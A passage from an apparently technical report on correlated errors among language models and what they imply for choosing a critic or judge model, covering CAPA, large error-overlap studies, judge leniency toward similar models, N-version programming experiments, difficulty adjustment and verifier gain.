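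### CAPA with probabilities

The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Observed agreement becomes the chance that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

*c* = the average, over all questions, of the sum over options of *p*₁(option) × *p*₂(option)

In the expected level, the average probability that each model gives to the right option replaces its accuracy.

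Goel and colleagues illustrate this with two questions that have two options each. One model gives option A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Option A is right on the first question and wrong on the second. Both models choose A each time, so they are right and wrong on the same questions and their error consistency is 1. But the second model is less sure of its answers. Based on these probabilities, observed agreement is 0.61 and expected agreement is 0.505, so CAPA is only 0.21.

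Which version of CAPA to use depends on how the models will choose their answers. Suppose two copies of one model give the right option a probability of 0.6 on half of a set of two-option questions and 0.4 on the other half. The version that uses probabilities gives 0.04, which is reasonable if both copies sample their answers, because their errors are then nearly independent. If both always output the more probable option, they make exactly the same mistakes, and the version that uses chosen options correctly gives 1. For many closed models, only the chosen-option version can be used, because the provider doesn't release the probabilities.

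### Error overlap across hundreds of models

Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison of models' errors. The 42% matching rate reported earlier for Hugging Face comes from 349 open models on 12,032 questions, and the 60% rate for Helm comes from 71 models on 14,042 questions. Every pair of models on Hugging Face matched more often than random choice would produce, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

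The researchers also asked 20 models to rate, from 1 to 10, how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand and defined a model's error as its rating minus the human one. For two models of average quality from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation comes from errors in the human ratings. If the person rated a résumé too harshly, every model that rated it fairly appears to err in the same direction.

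Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to each dataset to find out which pairs of models have errors that overlap most. The first two columns below are rates of choosing the same wrong option, and the third is a correlation between rating errors.

| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two average models with nothing in common | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
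| Same architecture | +0.076 | no data | no data |
| First model one standard deviation more accurate | +0.014 | +0.055 | +0.015 |
| Second model one standard deviation more accurate | +0.013 | +0.054 | +0.028 |
| Further increase if both are | +0.023 | +0.026 | +0.043 |

On Helm, raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation adds about 0.14 to the predicted rate, roughly six times the effect of sharing a company. On Hugging Face the same change adds 0.05, which is less than the effect of sharing either a company or an architecture. Whether accuracy mattered more than origin therefore depended on the models compared. Many of the Hugging Face models are fine-tuned versions of a few bases, so shared origins were more common there.

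This study defines a model's "architecture" loosely, as the software class that loads it. This puts models from Falcon, DeepSeek and Yi under "Llama" with Meta's, and two fine-tuned versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 under "Mistral". The coefficient therefore mixes pairs that share base weights with pairs that share only a design, and it probably understates the effect of shared weights. The standard errors are probably too small as well, because the regression treats all 60,726 pairs as independent observations even though each model appears in 348 of them.

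One of the closest matches in the Helm data was between models from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those, differing on about four of some 3,000 joint failures. Two Llama models with a documented link, a vision model and the text-only model it was based on, matched 97% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the Google and Writer models. A buyer who paired them would nominally have a cross-family critic, but if that critic solved the questions itself, it would accept almost every error. A short test on shared questions would have revealed the problem.

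They also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, so different models clearly don't rank applicants independently. In a related simulation, however, firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest model from each AI company. These models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

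### What a judge's overall score hides

The inflated scores that Kim and colleagues found when a judge model's answers served as the key follow from the kind of counts used above:

inflation = same wrong answers − answers that the judge gets wrong and the other model gets right

In the 100-question example this is 9 − 8 = 1, so the generator would score 81% when its true accuracy is 80%. The score is only one point too high even though 17 of the 100 verdicts are wrong, because the two kinds of wrong verdict nearly cancel. A buyer should therefore count them separately. Inflation is higher for a weaker model, because it makes more errors for the judge to repeat and gives fewer right answers to questions the judge gets wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each combination of judge and model against true answers.

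Goel and colleagues tested a more realistic kind of judge that reads an answer and decides whether it is right. They had 39 models answer 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions twice, once by choosing an option and once in free text. They calculated CAPA from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families marked the free-text answers without a reference answer. Each judge's score for a model was the share of that model's free-text answers it marked as right.

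Judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. The correlation between score and CAPA averaged 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%). The pattern also held across families.

Better models deserve higher scores, and they also tend to resemble capable judges, so accuracy could produce this correlation without any bias. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly score and similarity are correlated after removing what multiple-choice accuracy predicts about each. These ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and all nine were statistically significant. The lowest, 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B, was also the least certain, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.60. For Qwen2.5-72B, a rise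 of 0.1 in CAPA at constant accuracy was associated with a score about 4.7 points higher.

The control removes the link between a model's score and its average accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the judges marked free-text answers. The models wrote out their reasoning only for the free-text answers. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did unusually well in free text compared with their multiple-choice results, and five of the nine judges come from those two families. When a Qwen judge gives a Qwen model a surprisingly high score, the model's answers may be better than expected from its multiple-choice accuracy. This could account for some of the Qwen2.5-7B result.

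The control also doesn't show whether the judge accepted more wrong answers, because the score counts every answer the judge accepted, right or wrong. A similar judge accepts more of both. In the 100-question example, the comparison-style critic accepts 81 answers, with 72 right and 9 wrong. If the two models' errors were independent and everything else stayed the same, it would accept 67, with 64 right and 3 wrong. Similarity therefore raises the score by 14 points, 8 of which come from right answers.

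Goel and colleagues also ran a check that comes closer to measuring the false acceptance rate. A panel of five models with access to the reference answers decided which free-text answers were correct. Most judges accepted too many of the answers the panel had marked wrong. Llama-3.1-8B did so for both weak and strong models, while Qwen2.5-72B was good at catching weak models' mistakes but became lenient with stronger models. Goel and colleagues attribute this leniency to the strong models' similarity to the judge, but strong models' errors are also subtler, and these data can't separate the two explanations. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Proving that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a good method for that.

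### More accurate models err more alike

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test the link between accuracy and shared errors that Kim and colleagues had found. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. On both MMLU-Pro and a set of 23 reasoning tasks, the models' mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups.

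Two accurate models could make the same errors without having shared any training or learned the same false beliefs. They have few errors left, and many of these may be on questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Goel and colleagues checked for this by grouping the questions by how many models got them right. Similarity was about the same at every level of difficulty, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. This is evidence against difficulty as the main cause, though the check is coarser than a full difficulty adjustment.

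The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models than among base models, perhaps because developers used similar instruction data. But instruction-tuned models were also overconfident, and CAPA tends to be higher when models put most of their probability on one option. Repeating the comparison using only the option each model chose, without its probabilities, would help separate these explanations.

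Changing the architecture had no consistent effect. Goel and colleagues compared Falcon3 Mamba, which does not use the transformer design of most language models, with a Falcon3 transformer and with similarly accurate Llama and Mistral models. Among base models, the two Falcons were the most similar pair, with a CAPA of 0.06 against 0.04 or less for the others. After instruction tuning, the Falcon transformer's errors were closer to those of Llama (0.17) and Mistral (0.16) than to those of Falcon3 Mamba (0.11).

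*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern in the errors of language-model judges, which had to choose the better of two answers on RewardBench, a benchmark of such pairs. The errors of frontier judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini judges. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07. On this test, switching from one frontier provider to another would not have made errors more independent, while switching to an open-weight judge would have made them much more independent but reduced accuracy.

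Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons about safety, the frontier judges lost most of their advantage in accuracy, but the GPT, Claude and Grok judges still had much more correlated errors than the open-weight judges, by 0.29 on average. Similar safety training may lead them to the same verdicts, which count as shared errors whenever they differ from the human labels, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

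### Results on newer models

Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier. The newest models on Helm, for instance, were from the same generation as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A company preprint, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), measured phi for 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, phi averaged 0.528 for pairs from the same family and 0.459 for pairs from different families. On MMLU-Pro, the averages were 0.402 and 0.380.

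These differences are easier to judge as missed questions. If two models have the same error rate *e*, the critic misses this share of the questions that the generator gets wrong:

*e* + (1 − *e*) × phi

Suppose both models are wrong on 20% of questions. With the phi values from the mixed set, a same-family critic would miss 62% of the generator's errors and a cross-family critic would miss 57%. With the MMLU-Pro values, they would miss 52% and 50%. A critic whose errors were independent of the generator's would miss 20%. Changing the critic's family therefore leaves most of the overlap, at least when the critic solves the questions itself.

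The comparison includes only nine same-family pairs out of 105, because only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have more than one model in the set. Chen gives no margin of error for the difference. Each of the nine pairs combines models of different sizes, such as Claude Opus and Claude Haiku. Kim and colleagues found less overlap between models that differ in size, so two models of similar size from the same family might share more errors than these figures suggest. It's also unclear from these results whether overlap has grown since 2025, because the earlier studies used other measures and other questions.

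### Counting the same error without answer options

Most work that people give to a critic has no list of answers to choose from, but Goel and colleagues tested CAPA only on multiple-choice questions because comparing free-text answers is still an unsolved problem. The basic difficulty is deciding when two wrong answers are the same.

For short answers, one can convert both to a standard form, so that 0.5 and 1/2 match, and then compare them exactly. Goel and colleagues recommend a version of CAPA for this case that treats the chance of two independent models giving the same wrong answer as zero. The expected level in the 100-question example then falls to 0.64, and CAPA rises slightly to 0.47. The assumption is sound for long answers but weak for questions such as "how many days?", where two unrelated slips can easily produce the same small number, which would make this version of CAPA overstate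 the overlap.

Numerical estimates have no natural dividing line between right and wrong, so it makes more sense to correlate the size and direction of each model's errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) did this for 15 small models making rough estimates of quantities. The mean correlation between two models' errors, averaged over repeated attempts, was 0.83. A few extreme questions inflated that figure, and methods that limit their influence gave 0.64 to 0.67. Errors weren't distinguishably more alike between models from the same family than between other models. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, but removing those questions made little difference.

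A model's separate attempts at a question varied almost independently around its average error on that question, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Self-checking by asking the same model again therefore averages out the random part of its error but not the systematic part, which other models largely shared on this task.

Two models' signed errors can be highly correlated even if the models share no false beliefs. If a forecasting error is the forecast minus the outcome, both models' errors include the same outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. A fair comparison requires a baseline, such as human forecasters scored in the same way on the same questions. The paper cites a typical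 range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but takes it from earlier research. The study of rough estimates dealt with a related problem by removing the trend that depends on the size of the true answer, which left correlations of 0.60 to 0.69.

Code, proofs and reports need a definition of shared error based on content. One workable rule is that two outputs contain the same error if the same correction would fix both. If two models each write a function that averages a list, and both functions crash when the list is empty, they share an error even if their code looks different. If one function crashes on an empty list and the other rounds incorrectly, both models have failed, but they have made different errors. A test suite can help sort these errors by recording which inputs fail and what each program returns, although a single broad test may group unrelated faults together.

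For text, people have to match the faults, or at least check the matches. They should list each output's faults without knowing which model wrote it, and only then decide which faults match. It helps to report both a strict count and a loose one, because two faults can be similar without being identical. Jin and colleagues' figure of 79.0% for repeated errors on medical images, for example, was a loose count. If a language model does the matching, people should check a sample of its decisions, because that model may be related to one of the models being compared.

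Question format can also change how often models fail together. Chen asked questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, without their answer options and had a panel of five language models grade the replies. All the models in the pool failed on the same 12.7% of the questions. Chen attributes this to the format rather than the subject, because joint failure was less of a problem when the same questions came with options. With four options, some model in a large pool will often guess right. Overlap measured on multiple-choice questions may therefore poorly predict overlap on free-text answers.

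### Errors in the measurement

Estimates from a small test are imprecise. In the 100-question example, the true rate of agreement when both models are wrong could plausibly be from 0.47 to 0.91, because the estimate is based on only 12 joint failures, and phi could be from about 0.3 to 0.7. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the margins shrink to about ±0.08 for the agreement rate and ±0.07 for phi. Even then, testing a single pair of models could not reliably detect a family difference as small as Chen's 0.02 on MMLU-Pro.

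Grading software can create or hide shared errors. Chen's first grading program looked for the first letter of the answer and misread long replies. For Llama 4 Maverick, this changed the measured accuracy by 26 percentage points. If two models share a formatting habit that the grader can't handle, they will appear to fail on the same questions. Reading a sample of the joint failures by hand is an easy way to catch these grading errors.

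Models may also favour certain answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in their errors followed the letter rather than the question when the options were reordered. This pattern depended heavily on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it may matter less for pairs of capable models. The remedy is to ask each question with its options in several orders and count it as correct only if the model is right every time. Ali also found that one model's errors on different questions became linked when a whole run used the same random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt, so these should vary too.

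When models sample their answers, a single run shows only some of the errors they might make. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore takes five answers per question from each of two models and counts how many of the 25 possible pairs contain the same wrong answer. It estimates how many matches to expect by chance from how often the other models in the study choose the same wrong answer to that question. This estimate accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others, whereas CAPA assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting.

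Two correlations are comparable only if they are of the same kind and come from similar tasks. For the same answers from 67 models on MATH-500, Chen reports an average correlation of 0.53 using phi and 0.78 using the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes a hidden continuous score behind each right-or-wrong result. In an experiment with 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, Goel and colleagues found that similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between the pairs. A published overlap figure is therefore a weak guide to a different kind of work, and a buyer should measure candidate critics on the generator's own task.

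## Separating shared difficulty from shared training

Two models can fail on many of the same questions without sharing any training, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a third of the questions are hard. Each model misses a hard question with probability 0.6, independently of the other model, and never misses the other questions. Each model is then wrong on 20% of the questions, and both are wrong on 12%. These rates match the earlier 100-question example, so phi is again 0.50, and both models would be wrong on only 4% of the questions if their failures were unrelated.

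The two models here have nothing in common except the questions, though the counts alone might suggest shared training. This matters for choosing a critic because a model from another family may have learned from different data but is still given the same hard questions.

### How difficulty makes failures coincide

Software engineers worked this out in the 1980s. They were studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote among the versions. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, define θ(x) as the share of programmers, in a real or imagined population, whose program would fail on input x. For two programs chosen at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Over all inputs this gives

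P(both fail) = average of θ² = *p*² + variance of θ

where *p* is the average of θ, the failure rate of a typical program. A variance can't be negative, so programs chosen this way fail together at least as often as independent ones would. They match the independent rate only if every input is equally hard. In the example, *p*² is 0.04 and the variance is 0.08, which add up to the 12%.

Variation in difficulty can make a majority vote less accurate than a single model. If a third of the questions on a test are hard, and three models each miss 60% of those independently and none of the others, each model is wrong on 20% of the test. The majority is wrong on 64.8% of the hard questions, or 21.6% of the test. If the same three models failed independently across the whole test, the majority would be wrong on 10.4%.

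Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, because an input that is hard for one may be easy for another. For one program from method A and one from method B, the same reasoning gives

P(both fail) = *p*_A × *p*_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

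Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If A and B each miss 60% of the questions in a different third of the set and none elsewhere, they never fail together. If their hard thirds overlap only by chance, the covariance is zero and both fail on 4% of all questions, as independent models would. A mixed pair never fails together more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair, but it can fail together more often than the A–A pair if B is much less reliable.

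If model families are treated as methods, choosing a critic from another family is a bet that different questions are hard for the two families. But the formulas describe averages over many possible models. Popov and Strigini (1998) point out in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* that such averages don't predict how a specific pair will behave, and a buyer always chooses a specific pair.

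*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each software version more reliable but may make the versions' failures less diverse. Something similar could partly explain why more accurate language models make more similar errors, if developers fix the easy mistakes first and every model is left with the hard ones.

### Experiments with independently written programs

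*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was run on a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

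The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed. The universities' different teaching didn't prevent shared failures. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected by chance.

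Knight and Leveson's calculation assumes that a given program is equally likely to fail on every test. Their result therefore rules out only the combination of independence and constant difficulty, and doesn't show whether the programmers shared misconceptions or some inputs were just harder. The faults suggest a mixture of the two. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every test where the second did. But sharing a fault doesn't guarantee many joint failures. Four programmers wrongly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and this fault made programs fail together on only eight tests.

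Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students strongly criticized the experiment. They argued that the development process was casual, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that their own experiments at UCLA had found few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their programs before the acceptance check, and that these programs failed less often than the programs in those UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also noted that the UCLA researchers had counted faults but never tested whether failures were independent. This matters because different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and a voting system compares only their outputs.

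The more convincing reply was a second experiment, in which a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. But Cai, Lyu (another of the critics) and Vouk still described fault correlation as debatable in a later study, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models from several developers with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. These joint failures occurred across different agents and languages. Ron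 and colleagues attribute most of them to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson attributed none of their shared faults to the specification. If the task description causes an error, a critic from another family may misread it in the same way.

Majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, and the rest failed about 416 times each, close to the full set of 429 joint failures. So in this experiment, adding two more programs tended to either remove all the failures or leave most of the shared ones.

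### Estimating difficulty from other models

Researchers have to estimate how hard a question is for language models. Kuai and colleagues tested 18 models from six families on 1,000 biology and psychology questions from MMLU-Pro. For each pair of models, they defined a question's difficulty *d* as the share of the other 16 models that got it wrong. They left out the pair so that its own failures wouldn't count as evidence of difficulty.

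They then fit a curve for each model that gives its probability of failing at each level of difficulty. If two models are independent once difficulty is accounted for, the chance that both fail is the product of their two probabilities, *p*₁*p*₂. The researchers compare this with what happened, giving more weight to easy questions:

index = average of (1 − *d*) × (*F* − *p*₁*p*₂)

Here *F* is 1 if both models fail and 0 otherwise. A joint failure on an easy question counts for much more than one on a hard question because it is stronger evidence of a shared flaw. Suppose two of the other 16 models miss a question, and each model in the pair has a 10% chance of missing a question that easy. If both miss it, the question contributes 0.875 × 0.99, or 0.87. If 12 of the 16 miss a question, and each model in the pair has an 80% chance of missing a question that hard, a joint failure contributes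 0.25 × 0.36, or 0.09.

Kuai and colleagues test whether an index is larger than chance would produce by simulating the two models failing independently with their fitted probabilities. They recalculate the index in each of many simulations and compare the real value with the simulated ones. They also correct for the number of pairs they test, since some would look unusual by luck.

A second measure is based on how often the models choose the same wrong answer. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so the researchers estimate each one's popularity from the other models that missed the question. The expected chance of a match is the sum of the squared popularities. The measure adds up the matches beyond this expectation, giving more weight to questions where a match was unlikely.

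Same-family pairs make up 21 of the 153 pairs but six of the ten with the highest index. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B rank first, but the second-ranked pair, Llama 2 70B and Qwen1.5 110B, is cross-family. These four models form six pairs, all of which are in the top ten, and none of the four is labelled as an instruction-tuned or chat version. They may fail on easy questions for a shared reason unrelated to family, such as trouble following the answer format. On the same-wrong-answer measure, a cross-family pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, also ranks second.

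Both measures may overestimate dependence because questions with the same estimated difficulty still differ in true difficulty, especially when the estimate comes from only 16 models. Eckhardt and Lee's variance therefore remains within each level of estimated difficulty and adds joint failures unrelated to shared training.

The second measure estimates each wrong option's popularity after adding one imaginary vote to it, which greatly distorts the estimate when there are nine wrong options and few real votes. Suppose six other models miss a question, four choose the same wrong option, and the other two each choose a different one. Among those six models, 40% of the pairs match, but the formula gives an expected match rate of only 17%. Ordinary agreement on a tempting option can then be mistaken for evidence of shared training.

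### Whether dependence predicts lenient judging

Kuai and colleagues next tested whether dependence is linked to lenient judging. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini judged the models' answers to 1,000 different questions on law and business. They took a judge's precision, the share of its accepted answers that were right, and subtracted its precision on one model's answers. They treat a positive difference as a sign that the judge is too lenient towards that model.

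This difference had a rank correlation of 0.508 with the index for joint failures and 0.520 with the same-wrong-answer measure. The link also appeared on MATH-500, a set of math problems without answer options, with correlations of 0.441 and 0.457. The *p*-values imply that these correlations come from only about 34 judge–model pairs for MMLU-Pro and 26 for MATH-500.

Precision, however, is the accepted accuracy from the first section, so it depends on how accurate the judged model is. If a judge passes 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them, its precision is 90% for a model that is right 80% of the time but only 69% for a model that is right half the time. If it judges equal numbers of answers from both, its overall precision is 81%. By this measure it is about 11 points too lenient towards the weaker model, even though it treats both models alike.

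Weaker models can also score higher on the index, because they miss more of the questions that other models get right. Accuracy could therefore produce at least part of the correlation, even if judges are not especially lenient towards related models. Kuai and colleagues don't report a control for this. Their other results fit this explanation but don't prove it. A difficulty-adjusted correlation, which is less sensitive to how often each model fails, had a rank correlation of only 0.151 with the leniency measure (not statistically significant). Without the extra weight on easy questions, the index's correlation with leniency fell to 0.289 on MMLU-Pro and 0.032 on MATH-500. A cleaner test would compare each judge's false acceptance rates across models.

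Kuai and colleagues also tried to improve a panel of the three judges by giving less weight to a judge that was strongly dependent on the other judges or on the model under review. They tested the weighted panel on 500 questions that they hadn't used to set the weights.

| How the panel combines its votes | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0.847 | 0.870 |
| Weights based on each judge's accuracy | 0.881 | 0.891 |
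| Weights based on accuracy and dependence | 0.882 | 0.896 |

The paper's main result is a 3.5-point gain over a simple majority vote. Accuracy weights alone provide 3.4 of those points, so there is little sign that the dependence scores helped.

### Why adjusted correlations are often near zero

Other researchers adjust for difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, then predicts each model's chance of a right answer from them. The residual is the actual result minus the prediction. The correlation between two models' residuals measures how much they still tend to fail together after the adjustment.

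*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) applies this method to 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA, a measure of agreement that allows for the models' accuracies, was 0.498. After an adjustment for difficulty, the median residual correlation was −0.018. The study is self-published on the website Future Shock and credits "Beacon Bot" as a co-author. Only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs of models had enough questions in common to compare, and readers can't reproduce the whole analysis from the public data.

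*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), a preprint by researchers at MIT and Cornell Tech, found a similar drop in better-documented data. It reanalysed the Helm and Hugging Face results that Kim and colleagues used in their peer-reviewed study. When the analysis let questions differ in difficulty, the correlations between models fell sharply, some from strongly positive to slightly negative.

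Zinner's median is weak evidence against shared training, because a standard fit makes the average residual correlation slightly negative however much the models have in common. The fit sets each question's difficulty so that the predicted number of failures matches the actual number, which means the models' residuals on each question add up to zero. If some pairs have positive residual correlations, others must have negative ones. Looking at which pairs are above the average is more informative.

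Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by fitting the method to OpenAI's models alone. The models' errors then seemed almost unrelated, because the method counted questions that OpenAI's models tend to miss as hard. As they added models from other developers, the correlations among the OpenAI models' errors reappeared. They saw the same pattern in 40 random forests, a simpler kind of machine-learning model, trained to predict people's incomes.

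A flexible enough adjustment for difficulty can provably account for any pattern of joint failures. With enough hidden properties for each question, the adjustment can predict every failure, so even two identical models can look independent. Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand what counts as difficulty. For a buyer, a question should count as difficult if it is hard for every model family, but not if it is hard only for Qwen models.

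Comparing pairs reveals some signs of shared origin. Ali made this kind of adjustment for 24 models, and of the 276 pairs, one Phi pair and one Llama pair had the highest residual correlations. On Hugging Face, Jo and colleagues found two clusters of models that matched developer and family more closely than subject strengths. They take this as evidence of some real dependence there. On HELM, which has fewer kinds of models, they couldn't tell whether the models were independent or all alike.

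Zinner's clusters, however, barely matched the developers' families. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, they scored 0.012 in the large dataset and −0.071 in a new test of ten models on 1,500 fresh questions. In the new test, models from different families still showed a small positive dependence of 0.068 after the adjustment. So the evidence for a link to family is mixed, and a buyer can't tell from the family name alone which pairs share the most errors.

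Models can also fail together because they receive the same bad input. In a separate stress test, Zinner gave models strongly conflicting instructions, and joint failures became about 4.3 times as common. A difficulty adjustment based on ordinary questions does not predict this increase.

### What the adjustment hides

Suppose many websites repeat a false claim and every model has learned it. All the models then miss the question, so the adjustment treats it as very hard. In Kuai and colleagues' index, *d* is 1 and the question gets no weight. Yet a critic from any of these families would probably accept the false answer. The adjustment therefore removes the errors that changing the critic's family can't fix, and these may be the most dangerous.

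A buyer therefore needs both the total number of joint failures and the number left after the adjustment. Suppose a generator and two possible critics each miss 20 of 100 questions, and the questions vary in difficulty as they did in the opening example.

| Per 100 questions | Critic from the same family | Critic from another family |
|---|---|---|
| Joint failures expected by chance | 4 | 4 |
| Added by differences in difficulty | 8 | 8 |
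| Left after the adjustment | 2 | 0 |
| Total joint failures | 14 | 12 |
| Share of the generator's errors the critic also makes | 70% | 60% |

Changing the family removes all the dependence left after the adjustment, but the new critic still makes 60% of the generator's errors. The drop from two to zero measures the gain from changing the family, and the total of 12 measures the remaining risk. A residual correlation near zero means that another family is unlikely to help much, but it doesn't mean that the critic is safe to rely on.

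Models can all fail on the same problem more often than the correlations between pairs of models predict. According to TeckNexus, a trade publication, Chen found that all 67 models in his study failed on the same 5.2% of the MATH-500 problems, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. A critic chosen from these models, whatever its family, would also get those problems wrong if it tried to solve them itself.

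Measuring difficulty with people instead of models can help reveal such blind spots. If most people can answer a question and every model gets it wrong, the models probably share a flaw, whereas a question that people also miss may just be hard or have a mistake in its answer key. Jo and colleagues caution that a human baseline depends on which people are chosen. A critic that checks medical or legal work should be compared with people who know the field.

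## Scoring a generator and critic together, and what direct comparisons have found

Counts of joint failures can give a reason to avoid a critic, but they don't measure how much it improves the answers people end up using. That improvement depends on the generator and the critic together. A critic with higher accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, can improve those answers less than a critic with lower accuracy.

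Suppose a generator is right on 90% of questions. A critic that accepts every answer is 90% accurate but useless. A second critic that accepts 85% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones is only 84% accurate, yet 96.8% of the answers it accepts are right. Verifier gain, the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the generator's own accuracy, is zero for the first critic and 6.8 points for the second.

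### What verifier gain measures

Lu and colleagues use verifier gain because it predicts what happens when a generator keeps answering a question until the critic accepts. On each attempt, the chance of an accepted right answer is *at*, and the chance of an accepted wrong answer is (1 − *a*)*f*. Let *r* be the chance of a rejection, which is whatever remains. The first accepted answer is right with probability

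*at*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *at*/(1 − *r*) = *at*/(*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

Each term in the sum is the chance of a given number of rejections followed by an accepted right answer. The sum equals the formula for accepted accuracy from the first section, so verifier gain is the improvement from unlimited retries.

With a strict critic, a limited number of retries can give much lower accuracy than unlimited retries. For a generator that is right half the time and a critic with *t* = 0.30 and *f* = 0.05, unlimited retries give 85.7% accuracy. If the system instead stops after a fixed number of attempts and keeps the last answer even if the critic rejected it, accuracy is 79.4% with ten attempts and 61.4% with three.

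Verifier gain also doesn't show how many attempts it takes to get an accepted answer. Only the ratio *t*/*f* affects it, so a lenient critic with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 has the same gain as a strict one with *t* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.1. With the same generator, the lenient critic accepts an answer about every 1.7 attempts on average, and the strict one every five. The strict critic also rejects 70% of the right answers, which the gain doesn't show either.

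The formula also treats every question as equally hard, which can make it overstate the gain. Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, and the critic has *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.4 on all of them. The generator's overall accuracy is 50%, and the formula predicts that retries will raise it to 69.2%. But the generator retries each question separately. Accuracy rises to 95.3% on the easy questions but only to 20% on the hard ones, where the critic usually accepts a wrong answer before the generator produces a right one. Average accuracy is therefore 57.6%, a gain of 7.6 points instead of the predicted 19.2.

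When *t* and *f* are constant and *t* is higher, uneven difficulty always makes the pooled formula overestimate accepted accuracy. *Variation in Verification* avoids this by sampling 64 answers to each question, calculating accepted accuracy for that question, and then averaging across questions.

Lu and colleagues tested whether their score predicts the improvement from real retries. They ran all 144 generator-critic pairings of 12 models, allowed up to ten attempts per question, and kept the last answer if the critic never accepted one. Pairs with a higher predicted gain tended to improve more, and the correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three. This supports using verifier gain to rank pairs, but it doesn't show that accuracy rises by the predicted amount, and the example above gives a reason to expect a smaller rise.

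### Lu and colleagues' comparison of three pairings

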